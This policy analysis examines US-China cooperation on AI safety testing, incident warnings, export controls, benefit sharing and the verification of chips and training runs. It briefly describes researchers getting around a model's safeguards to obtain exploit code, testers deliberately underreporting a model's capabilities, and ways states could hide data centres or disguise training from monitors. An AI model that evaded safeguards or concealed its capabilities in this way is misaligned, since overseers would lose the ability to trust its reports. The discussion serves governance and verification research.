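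The comparison rests on the authors' judgement because they had no measurements to use. It deliberately leaves out the benefits of each area, and it is not advice to avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. Leaving out the benefits makes the comparison less useful for choosing where to start, since cooperation can be safe because the partners exchange very little. An agreement on terminology, for example, might pass all four tests while doing almost nothing to prevent an accident.

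One proposal closely resembles the sharing of permissive action links, the locks developed for nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Countries could develop common standards for protecting model weights against theft without revealing the weights or their own security arrangements. Each would be safer if criminals and terrorists could not steal the other's most dangerous models. But while the American officials who offered to share nuclear locks were not hoping to steal Soviet bombs, each government may want to get into the other's AI laboratories. Helping the other improve its security would also make it harder for its own spies to get in.

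### How one joint test could go wrong

Evaluations are one of the two harder areas for cooperation. For example, the two governments might want to know whether a new model could help someone shut down a power grid.

The test could advance a dangerous capability, even though it would not make any model more capable by itself. Developers may use a demanding test to measure their progress and train their models to do well on it, and a model that does well on this one is good at attacking power grids.

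The second risk is that sharing test methods could help the other country improve its models. Testers need to know the most a model can do, so they look for instructions and tools that improve its performance. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts at first, and American testers find a method that raises this to 45 per cent. If they share the method, Chinese engineers can try it on their own models. Even a simple method can be valuable. Telling models to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and some developers have since built it into their products.

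A realistic test would also need details of how a real grid works and where it is vulnerable, which neither government would want the other to see. If Chinese testers ran the test at an American laboratory, they would need access to the model and the computers around it. A hostile tester could use that access to copy files or leave a backdoor.

The governments could avoid most of these problems if each tested only its own models, on an imaginary power grid that both had agreed on, and kept its methods for improving performance to itself. They would share the test procedure and a threshold, for example that any model that succeeds in more than 30 per cent of attempts needs extra safeguards before release. The project would then be mostly a protocol, with the two sides coordinating instead of working jointly.

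Neither side could be sure, however, that the other had reported its scores honestly or tried hard enough to bring out what its model could do. In this example, a tester who wanted a low score could simply stop after the first attempt and report 20 per cent. The American and Soviet governments solved a similar problem in 1988 by letting each other's scientists measure a real nuclear explosion. For AI, each side might let the other run its own questions on its model inside a sealed environment. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of environments that keep the test data private.

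The official agenda involves both protocols and evaluations. An incident channel and the exchange of best practices that Bessent described both need protocols. Testing advanced models before release is an evaluation, but officials can discuss how they organise such tests without revealing the questions, the results or the methods that bring out the worst behaviour. Bessent's plans were therefore fairly cautious by Bucknall and colleagues' standards.

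### What should the talks achieve?

Analysts disagree about how much the two governments should attempt. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander favour a modest exchange of practice. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, similarly thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reports, though he warns that distrust could hold it back. On this view, officials and engineers learn how the other side works, and each country may improve its own testing whether or not its rival does, without either having to make a promise it could gain by breaking.

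The technology analyst Paul Triolo puts crisis management first. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, likewise want regular contact to begin before an emergency. The experts whom Lim and Kok (2026) cite in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* see room for crisis protocols and for work on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. Crisis management requires little of governments that otherwise disagree, because both lose if they mistake an accident for an attack. But it begins only after something has gone wrong, so it would do little about a model that causes irreversible harm within hours, or one whose failure nobody notices.

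Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, argues for negotiated constraints. Abiri goes partway, proposing that the next discussions cover what developers must do before they release a system. Of these aims, only constraints could stop either country from building something dangerous out of fear that the other will build it first. They are also the hardest to agree on, because each side has to verify that the other is complying and almost any limit favours one side.

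The form of the limit determines which side it favours. If the United States were six months ahead, a ban on models above a capability that American companies had already reached would let China catch up, while an equal slowdown would keep China behind. Washington would have reason to reject the first and Beijing the second, even if both thought an unlimited race was dangerous. The Baruch Plan had a similar problem, since the United States would have kept its bombs while the Soviet Union gave up its secrets.

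Many in China suspect that the United States wants to use AI safety talks to hold China back, and American policy gives them grounds for this suspicion. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked about it on 16 November, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" groupings (Zeng 2026, for the China News Service). The United States also imposed new curbs on AI chips around the time of the summit, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

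The safety proposals may still be sincere despite these actions. A government can want to stay ahead of a rival and also want that rival to avoid accidents, as American officials did when they encouraged the Soviet Union to put locks on its weapons. Suspicion has not stopped China from taking part, since Xi himself called for coordination in Shenzhen, but it probably affects which projects China will accept. A list of the chips in Chinese data centres would be very useful for enforcing export controls, while a warning about a runaway model would be of little use.

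Americans are suspicious too. Lim and Kok mention accusations of AI theft alongside the rivalry over the best models. An official who believes that China copies American models will worry that any technical exchange will give it another chance to do so.

What the two governments have agreed to so far most resembles crisis management, and Bessent has proposed adding an exchange of practice. Trump's reluctance about guardrails makes negotiated constraints unlikely soon, but crisis management and exchanges of practice could still prepare for them. Agreeing on what counts as a serious incident would settle part of what a limit would need to prevent, and engineers would learn which kinds of evidence the other side finds convincing.

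### Scientific reports and declarations

The United States and China can also cooperate through wider international efforts without negotiating directly. The International AI Safety Report, for example, reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, contributed to it, along with the European Union and the United Nations. Britain's technology ministry led the work, and an interim version came out in May 2024, the same month as the Geneva talks.

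Such a report largely avoids the four risks, because its authors review research and do not have to open their laboratories to one another. It gives negotiators from both countries a common account of the evidence, so they can spend less time arguing about whether a danger is real. But nobody is obliged to act on its findings. It also depends largely on what companies choose to make public, and they keep some of the most important evidence about the newest models private. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments may pressure the people who write such reports.

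A UN advisory body proposed a similar scientific panel that would report every year, and the General Assembly created one in August 2025. Two days after the September agreement, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with Washington was enough of a framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and was willing to keep talking to the United States as well, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has a particular interest in the UN because every country has a voice there, and many developing countries share its objections to exclusive groups. Such a forum is also slower and cannot easily handle a warning that has to reach one government within minutes.

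Other countries have tried to move ahead without the two rivals. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China did not. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

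The companies' signatures may matter more than the six governments', because several of the leading developers are American and can share warnings without waiting for the US government. But these companies cannot represent Chinese developers, and two other large American developers, Google and Meta, did not sign.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Four days earlier, in Shenzhen, Trump had rejected global regulation.

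## Sharing the benefits of AI: who offers what to whom

The talks between Washington and Beijing cover warnings and test methods, but not the models and chips that countries most want. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that export controls and Chinese access to American models should stay off the agenda. Companies and governments have shared models, chips and training in other ways, mostly with allies or with countries outside the rivalry.

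### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found previously unknown flaws in software, which defenders can repair if they find them before attackers use them to break in. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own software before attackers had similar tools. It did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Cisco and Amazon Web Services among the first partners.

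Within two months the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) then announced that the project would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their software would do great damage, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. The countries included India, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany, according to the Free Press Journal. The Financial Times, as cited by 9to5Mac (2026), reported that NATO joined too.

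No Chinese institution took part. At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model*, which summarises a New York Times report. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but the same access would also help them attack American systems. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea of granting it "politically radioactive" in the United States.

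China still benefits from Glasswing, because many of the new partners maintain software that organisations around the world rely on. When they repair a flaw, Chinese users who install the update are safer too. Many of the repairs are therefore closer to a public good, even though access to Mythos is a club good. Each repair may even remove a flaw that American spies could have used in China. Software that only Chinese organisations use doesn't benefit from these repairs.

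The exclusion may also matter less with time. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards. Glasswing therefore gives allies and some friendly third countries a head start over everyone else. Other American companies have favoured allies. In November, OpenAI gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*).

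### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

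The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were sound, the order did not keep this particular ability from China, which already had it.

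Before the order, the Commerce Department had never treated using a model over the internet as an export, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of cloud software. One of the order's two legal grounds was the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered foreigners from every country. An American customer with employees in Canada sued.

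The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls on both models and announced that exporting them no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

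The change seems to have been only partial. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still working with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its other partners at home and abroad. Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. The formal licence requirement had gone, but Anthropic apparently still wanted official approval before sharing its strongest model with allies.

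An order based partly on fears about China and Russia also cut off America's allies for almost three weeks. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of expert views from the Slovak think tank CEIAS (2026), Veronika Blablová suggests that such sudden changes could make China look like the more predictable partner.

### Chips and copied answers

American controls on chips are older and have lasted longer. From 2019 the United States kept the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. In October 2022 it banned exports of high-end Nvidia chips, and a year later it extended the limits to more of ASML's machines (Asia Times, 2026). Chips are easier to withhold than models, but Chinese companies have still bought restricted chips through smugglers and shell companies, and trained models in data centres in South-East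 Asia. Some members of Congress want to limit who can use American technology in such places.

Washington can also use chips to reward its partners. It relaxed its chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after the country supported it in the Iran conflict, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

Chinese companies may have used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, to get some of what the United States withholds. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government was finding evidence that Chinese models had been built on American ones. If so, a company that sells access to a model can end up sharing more than it intended. Closing a customer's account doesn't retrieve the answers the customer has already collected.

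### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's main offer to third countries is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which its premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States. Eight more, including Vietnam and Iran, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 16 members in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 members.

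The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI and opens membership to any state, according to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The organisation is supposed to match countries that need AI services with suppliers, help train people, align national rules and technical standards, and encourage joint research and open-source software. None of these functions involves inspecting AI systems, so WAICO has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards.

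A council of all the members makes decisions, with a quorum of two-thirds. It tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision. China has no veto under this rule, although it hosts the headquarters and will probably have more to offer than any other member.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency. The council can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, and WAICO can earn income from its projects. The agreement leaves the amounts to be decided later. In August, Blablová wrote in the CEIAS collection that outsiders knew little about WAICO's funding or specific plans.

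WAICO has delivered very little so far. The agreement comes into force once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, a foreign ministry spokesperson said three days later that China was the first to ratify and would keep working to get the organisation running. WAICO still needed two more ratifications at that point.

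China has made the most concrete promises so far. It offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, according to Fudan University's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). If all of these went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. Xi Jinping also promised cooperation centres with other regions and a weather warning system that uses AI.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents WAICO as a step towards making AI an international public good. Training places are not public goods, because a place given to a Kenyan official is unavailable to a Laotian one. A warning system is closer to being a public good if every country can receive its warnings.

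Blablová thinks WAICO mostly groups China's existing work with individual countries under one name. She expects China to gain partners, support for its positions at the UN and openings for Chinese AI in return. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19, writing in the same collection, fears that WAICO will help China promote state control of information as a normal way to govern AI.

WAICO's members may still get something useful. The Soviet Union probably wanted influence in return for its smallpox vaccine, but the vaccine still protected people. The United States was also working through the World Health Organization, though, so the competition between the superpowers contributed to a single campaign. WAICO includes Russia, which is America's rival but China's partner, and the organization has no role in relations between the two leading AI powers, the United States and China.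 It serves third countries and helps China compete for them.

### Open-weight models

Chinese companies that publish their model weights share more with Americans than either government has offered the other. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open, so American companies can use them without asking permission. This sharing doesn't require an agreement between the two countries, and it can continue even if their relations get worse.

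Open release makes models available to rivals, allies and third countries alike, but those who publish them do so largely to compete. In the CEIAS collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero argues that China wants open models to become the world's default, especially in poorer countries, where cost matters more than small gains in benchmark scores. Free weights also make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. The American government sees similar advantages. It does not restrict open models, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it credited them with "geostrategic value".

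Publishing a model does not give everyone the means to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A small country's health ministry would probably have to rent those chips, perhaps from the same foreign companies it hoped to avoid. Smaller open models need far less memory.

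The publisher also can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, which matters more if the model's safeguards are weak. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. MacCarthy and Schonander think American and Chinese experts could usefully work together on the unsolved problem of making open models more secure. They advise against pressing China to stop publishing them, because Beijing would see this as a way to hold back its industry.

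Countries that rely on open models have no guarantee that developers will keep releasing them. García Herrero points out that companies can't charge much for a model anyone can run, and that fierce competition is already reducing Chinese developers' profits. If the developers run short of money or start keeping their best models private, these countries can still use the models they have downloaded but may fall behind.

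### What givers want, and what they could ask for

Governments and companies have offered some kinds of benefit much more freely than others:

| What the giver shares | Example | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a restricted model | Project Glasswing | Chosen organisations in the United States and friendly countries |
| Computing power | Advanced American chips | Allies and favoured partners, with tight limits for China |
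| Skills | China's 5,000 training places | Developing countries |
| Model weights | Kimi K3 | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Income from AI | None in these arrangements | Nobody yet |

A country can have cheap access to AI and still be worse off because of it. If foreign models replace its call-centre workers, for example, the profits and the tax on them go abroad.

Dennis and colleagues find three main motives behind calls for benefit sharing: helping poorer countries develop, letting them make their own choices about technology, and advancing the giver's foreign policy. Chinese officials speak mostly of the first two, but WAICO plainly also serves the third. Glasswing adds the giver's own safety, a motive closer to the one behind sharing locks for nuclear weapons. American companies and hospitals use software from other countries, so they are safer when its makers find the flaws first.

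Some proposals would offer benefits in return for safety commitments. *Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and together prevent outsiders from undercutting these commitments. The name recalls Atoms for Peace. On a small scale, Glasswing already requires organisations to meet security requirements before they get access.

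Such a bargain depends on what else the recipient can get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would gain 10 from access to American models and lose 6 by making the safety commitments. That is a net gain of 4, so it will probably accept if it has no other offer. If it can instead use a Chinese open model that is worth 7 to it and has no conditions, it will refuse. The United States could then ask only for commitments that reduce the country's gain by less than 3.

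Free models therefore limit what any supplier can demand. The nuclear suppliers dealt with a similar problem by bringing the Soviet Union into their group. The AI equivalent would be for the United States and China to set the same conditions, but China would then have to give up much of the advantage of publishing its models freely.

A direct trade between the rivals might let China buy better chips if it restricted its open models. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this kind of deal. The United States could verify China's promise fairly easily, since it would notice if a Chinese company published an open model. But if China later resumed publishing, the United States could hardly recover the chips, which would have helped to train the new models.

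### Objections to sharing

The main objection to sharing AI with a rival is that its armed forces may also benefit. One response is to share a more limited version, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5. The company says its improved safeguards block the method Amazon found in more than 99 per cent of cases, but they also block more harmless requests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such methods. A company could instead keep the model and tell the makers of Chinese software about the flaws it finds, though each report would help an attacker until the makers fixed the flaw. The military objection is strong against giving a rival Mythos but weak against sharing a weather warning system.

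Recipients, by contrast, worry about dependence. The June order showed that a foreign customer could lose an American model overnight because of a decision about someone else. Open weights partly solve this, because nobody can switch off a copy that a country runs on its own computers, but the country still needs chips, repairs and newer models. SESEC asks whether WAICO's members will in practice adopt Chinese standards, and Blablová expects standards to spread more through models and equipment than through documents. A country can protect itself better by using several suppliers, and competition between the United States and China makes this easier.

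Governments also worry about losing leverage, because a country that has handed over chips or published a model has less to bargain with. Chris McGuire, the former American official, wants tighter controls to keep the largest possible lead over China. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times argue that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Both could be right over different periods. The controls can slow Chinese developers now, since the smuggling suggests that American chips are hard to replace. But the controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, and once it can, American chips will be worth less in a bargain.

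## Which conditions mattered, and does AI meet them?

If a condition explains why rivals cooperated, it should usually be present where cooperation lasted and missing where cooperation failed or backfired. None of the six conditions fits this pattern perfectly, though separability comes close.

| Case and outcome | Verifiability | Low dual-use risk | Prestige | Separability | Host organisation | Low cost relative to benefit |
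|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox: succeeded | Yes: visible rash, outside commissions | Mostly: harmless vaccine, dangerous virus | Yes: both wanted standing in poorer countries | High: searchers needed no secrets | Yes: the WHO | Yes: the US recovered its money in about two months |
| Geophysical Year: succeeded, except on rockets | Weak: each side counted the data it received | Mixed: auroras harmless, satellites not | Yes, but China left over recognition | High, except for rockets | Yes: CSAGI set the methods | Probably, though Soviet costs nearly doubled |
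| Antarctica: still in force | Yes for missiles, weak for antennas | Yes in 1959, less so now | Little evidence | Very high: stations far from home | No: no secretariat until 2004 | Yes: few sites to inspect |
| Atoms for Peace: spread reactors, helped India to a bomb | Weak at first, better from 1970 | No: reactors make plutonium | Yes: Eisenhower wanted to impress world opinion | High for the superpowers, whose weapons plants stayed closed | Partly: suppliers often bypassed the IAEA | Probably: small reactors won friends |
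| Nuclear locks and joint test measurement: modest sharing, then a ratified treaty | Locks needed none, the 1988 tests supplied it | Low for simple locks, higher beside a bomb | Little evidence | High for the idea of a lock, partial at test sites | None | Yes |
| AI safety work: talks and a planned warning channel | None so far | Depends on the finding | Weak: both want to lead | High for warnings, low for joint tests | None for the bilateral talks | Yes for warnings, doubtful for limits |
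| AI benefit sharing: mostly with allies and third countries | Possible for chips and online access, not for copied weights | No for the strongest models, yes for most courses | Yes, but for competing offers | High for online access, none for published weights | WAICO, without the US | Varies: weights are cheap to copy, chips are expensive |

### What inspectors could check

Verifiability mattered where a country could gain by breaking its word. Doubts about how well the size of nuclear tests could be measured helped delay the Threshold Test Ban Treaty for sixteen years, and India made its bomb with a reactor that was under very weak checks. But the Geophysical Year required little more than a count of the data each side sent, and Washington didn't need to know whether Moscow ever fitted locks to its weapons. A channel for AI warnings can likewise start without inspectors, but a limit on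 AI development needs them from the start, because a side that secretly ignored the limit would pull ahead.

The *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, an American group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, covers three things governments might check: where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for large training runs, and how the resulting models perform in tests. Governments might also check model weights. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish between confirming what a rival declares and finding what it has not declared.

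Chips are the easiest to follow, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Inspectors could therefore track each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but has matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular sites. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could probably do better.

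A chip could also help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such methods by readiness and finds that the software version of this check needs more engineering but no new science. Governments may still lack the staff and equipment to use what engineers build. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the American agency that enforces chip export controls was struggling with its existing checks in July 2026, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology.

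Hidden data centres are a bigger problem. Researchers often measure a data centre's size in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is recognisable in satellite images. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or hotel's rooftop equipment. A 12-metre container can hold 100 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure comes from a single study and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

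### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors who know where a data centre is still have to find out whether it is training a new model or just serving customers. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could start on the last three soon, but the results would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. A determined state could probably get round the technical methods until researchers make much more progress on them.

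*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows that the sensors are promising but immature. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and fitted a program to flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But the experiment covered only one chip running a small model, and nobody adapted the disguises to the detector. The method also failed without warning if the operator trained a model while the inspectors were making their reference recording. American seismologists had a similar calibration problem with Soviet nuclear tests.

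Counters built into the chips would be harder to fool. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into wide use. Counting from April 2026, they would be in wide use by late 2031 at the earliest. Human inspections and cloud companies' records are usable now, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely heavily on them. Ansari also argues that the equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as it reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

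The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic, finding that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would add verification equipment to data centres and run the analysis in a separate, newly built data centre that both sides had checked. The two estimates mostly concern different hardware. Equipment added to existing data centres could arrive sooner than a new generation of chips, but somebody would have to start paying for it now.

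Test results can also mislead, because a developer could test a weaker model than the one it uses, or not try hard to bring out what the model can do. Some chips have a sealed area that even their owner can't look into. A developer might use it to prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, without showing anyone the weights. This would address the problem of swapped models, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had tried hard enough in the test. Ansari thinks the method still needs research.

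Inspectors can compare digital fingerprints to confirm that two files of model weights are identical. But they can't prove that nobody has made another copy, just as smallpox inspectors can't prove that nobody has kept a vial. Bucknall and colleagues propose the more modest aim of letting outsiders check that a developer protects its weights properly, without seeing the weights.

### Better methods leave no trace

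Algorithmic progress is the hardest thing to see, because a better training method needs no new building, extra electricity or shipment of chips. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100s a few months to produce today. At that rate, it would take about 16,700 a year from now and 2,800 the year after. The number needed would fall below 10,000, where data centres start to become too small for satellites to detect, after about 15 months.

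Developers may already be close to that point. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations, according to its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would need

*10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds*

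which is between nine and ten months. A site of barely detectable size could therefore train such a model within a year, if its owner knew Anthropic's methods. Yet two of the four treaty proposals with numerical limits that Koopmanschap and Barten examine would prohibit only training runs above 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many. Both would require a licence above 10²⁵, but a licence is no use against someone who is hiding.

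One response is to limit results instead of computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each developer would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms also lower the loss, so such a limit would cover progress that a count of operations misses. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A rival government would also have to trust the reported figure unless it could measure the model's loss for itself.

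Verification is therefore good enough for an agreement about large, declared data centres, but probably not for one that limits how capable anyone's models may become. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote the study of nuclear locks, and the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying co-wrote it.

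### Which safety findings are safe to share?

Low dual-use risk only partly separates the successes from the failures. Military usefulness was part of the reason to join the Geophysical Year. The Belfer Center's *Arctic Technical Cooperation Amid Geopolitical Fragmentation*, a 2026 study of Cold War science in the far north, describes how both superpowers wanted data on ocean currents, polar magnetism and Arctic weather for military planning. Each expected to learn as much as it gave away. Atoms for Peace backfired because it gave India a new capability that no supplier could take back. So whether an AI safety finding has any military use matters less than whether it would give the rival a new and permanent capability.

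Some findings are fairly safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint work on how to label AI-generated images and text, and on whether tests are reliable, since a model that saw the questions during training will score too well. Software for running tests is also fairly safe to share, and an international network of AI safety institutes has already used British and Singaporean testing platforms in a pilot exercise. Training methods that make a model both safer and more useful are riskier to share, as are the techniques that testers use to get the best performance out of a model.

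Systems that monitor and control AI models are harder to classify. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could test such systems together without the same risks as testing the models. The tests themselves do seem to avoid those risks, but a country that can supervise its models well can also trust them with more work, including military work. Each side may still prefer that its rival's military AI be under control, which was the argument for sharing nuclear locks.

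Chinese researchers have a similar list. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests exchanges on how to test AI for safety, agreement on terms, and ways to communicate about incidents when nobody knows who is responsible. It also proposes exercises on system failures, which the two countries could run jointly or in parallel. Parallel exercises would let each country avoid showing its systems to the other.

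### Why data centres are not like Antarctic stations

Separability fits the record best. It was high for smallpox, Antarctica and most of the Geophysical Year, and low for the Baruch Plan and rocket data, where negotiators never reached full agreement. The joint nuclear tests of 1988 are a partial exception, since each side let foreign technicians work close to a bomb. But the tests involved only one announced explosion in each country, while relations were improving fast.

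When part of a subject was secret, the superpowers found ways to cooperate on the rest. The United States refused a proposal for flights over the Arctic between Murmansk and Fairbanks because they might have exposed missile defences in Alaska. Soviet institutions that could not release satellite data sent more of their harmless data than the rules required, according to the Belfer Center. AI developers could make similar substitutions, such as giving extra incident reports in place of test results they want to keep secret.

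An AI data centre is much harder to open to foreign inspectors than an Antarctic station, because it holds a company's most valuable models, its code and its customers' data, and some of those customers may be armed forces. Even a friendly evaluator may be unable to publish everything it sees. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the American evaluation group METR examined internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

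Under the same arrangement, METR saw the evidence and could still publish its main conclusions. Inspectors for a treaty could likewise report whether a country was complying and keep the details secret. Both governments would have to trust the inspectors, though, and it is hard to name AI evaluators that Washington and Beijing would both accept. Sensors outside the chips would help, because they reveal less than an inspector would learn by walking around the building.

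### Can rivals share the credit?

Prestige led the superpowers to join the smallpox campaign, but it also led China to withdraw from the Geophysical Year. It helped the smallpox campaign because the WHO could take the credit.

The US and Chinese governments both want to be seen to lead in AI. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), quotes Donald Trump's aim of being "the No 1 superpower in artificial intelligence". Seeking prestige by leading works against cooperation. China also seeks prestige from cooperation through WAICO, but would have to share it if the United States joined.

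The companies make this harder, since no vaccine maker in the smallpox campaign was trying to be known as the world's best. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes a more hopeful kind of competition. When Anthropic hires someone who liked one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says these companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also believes a company can influence others more if it is ahead. Such competition can spread safety methods without any agreement, but it also gives each company a reason to put its own name on them and to stay ahead.

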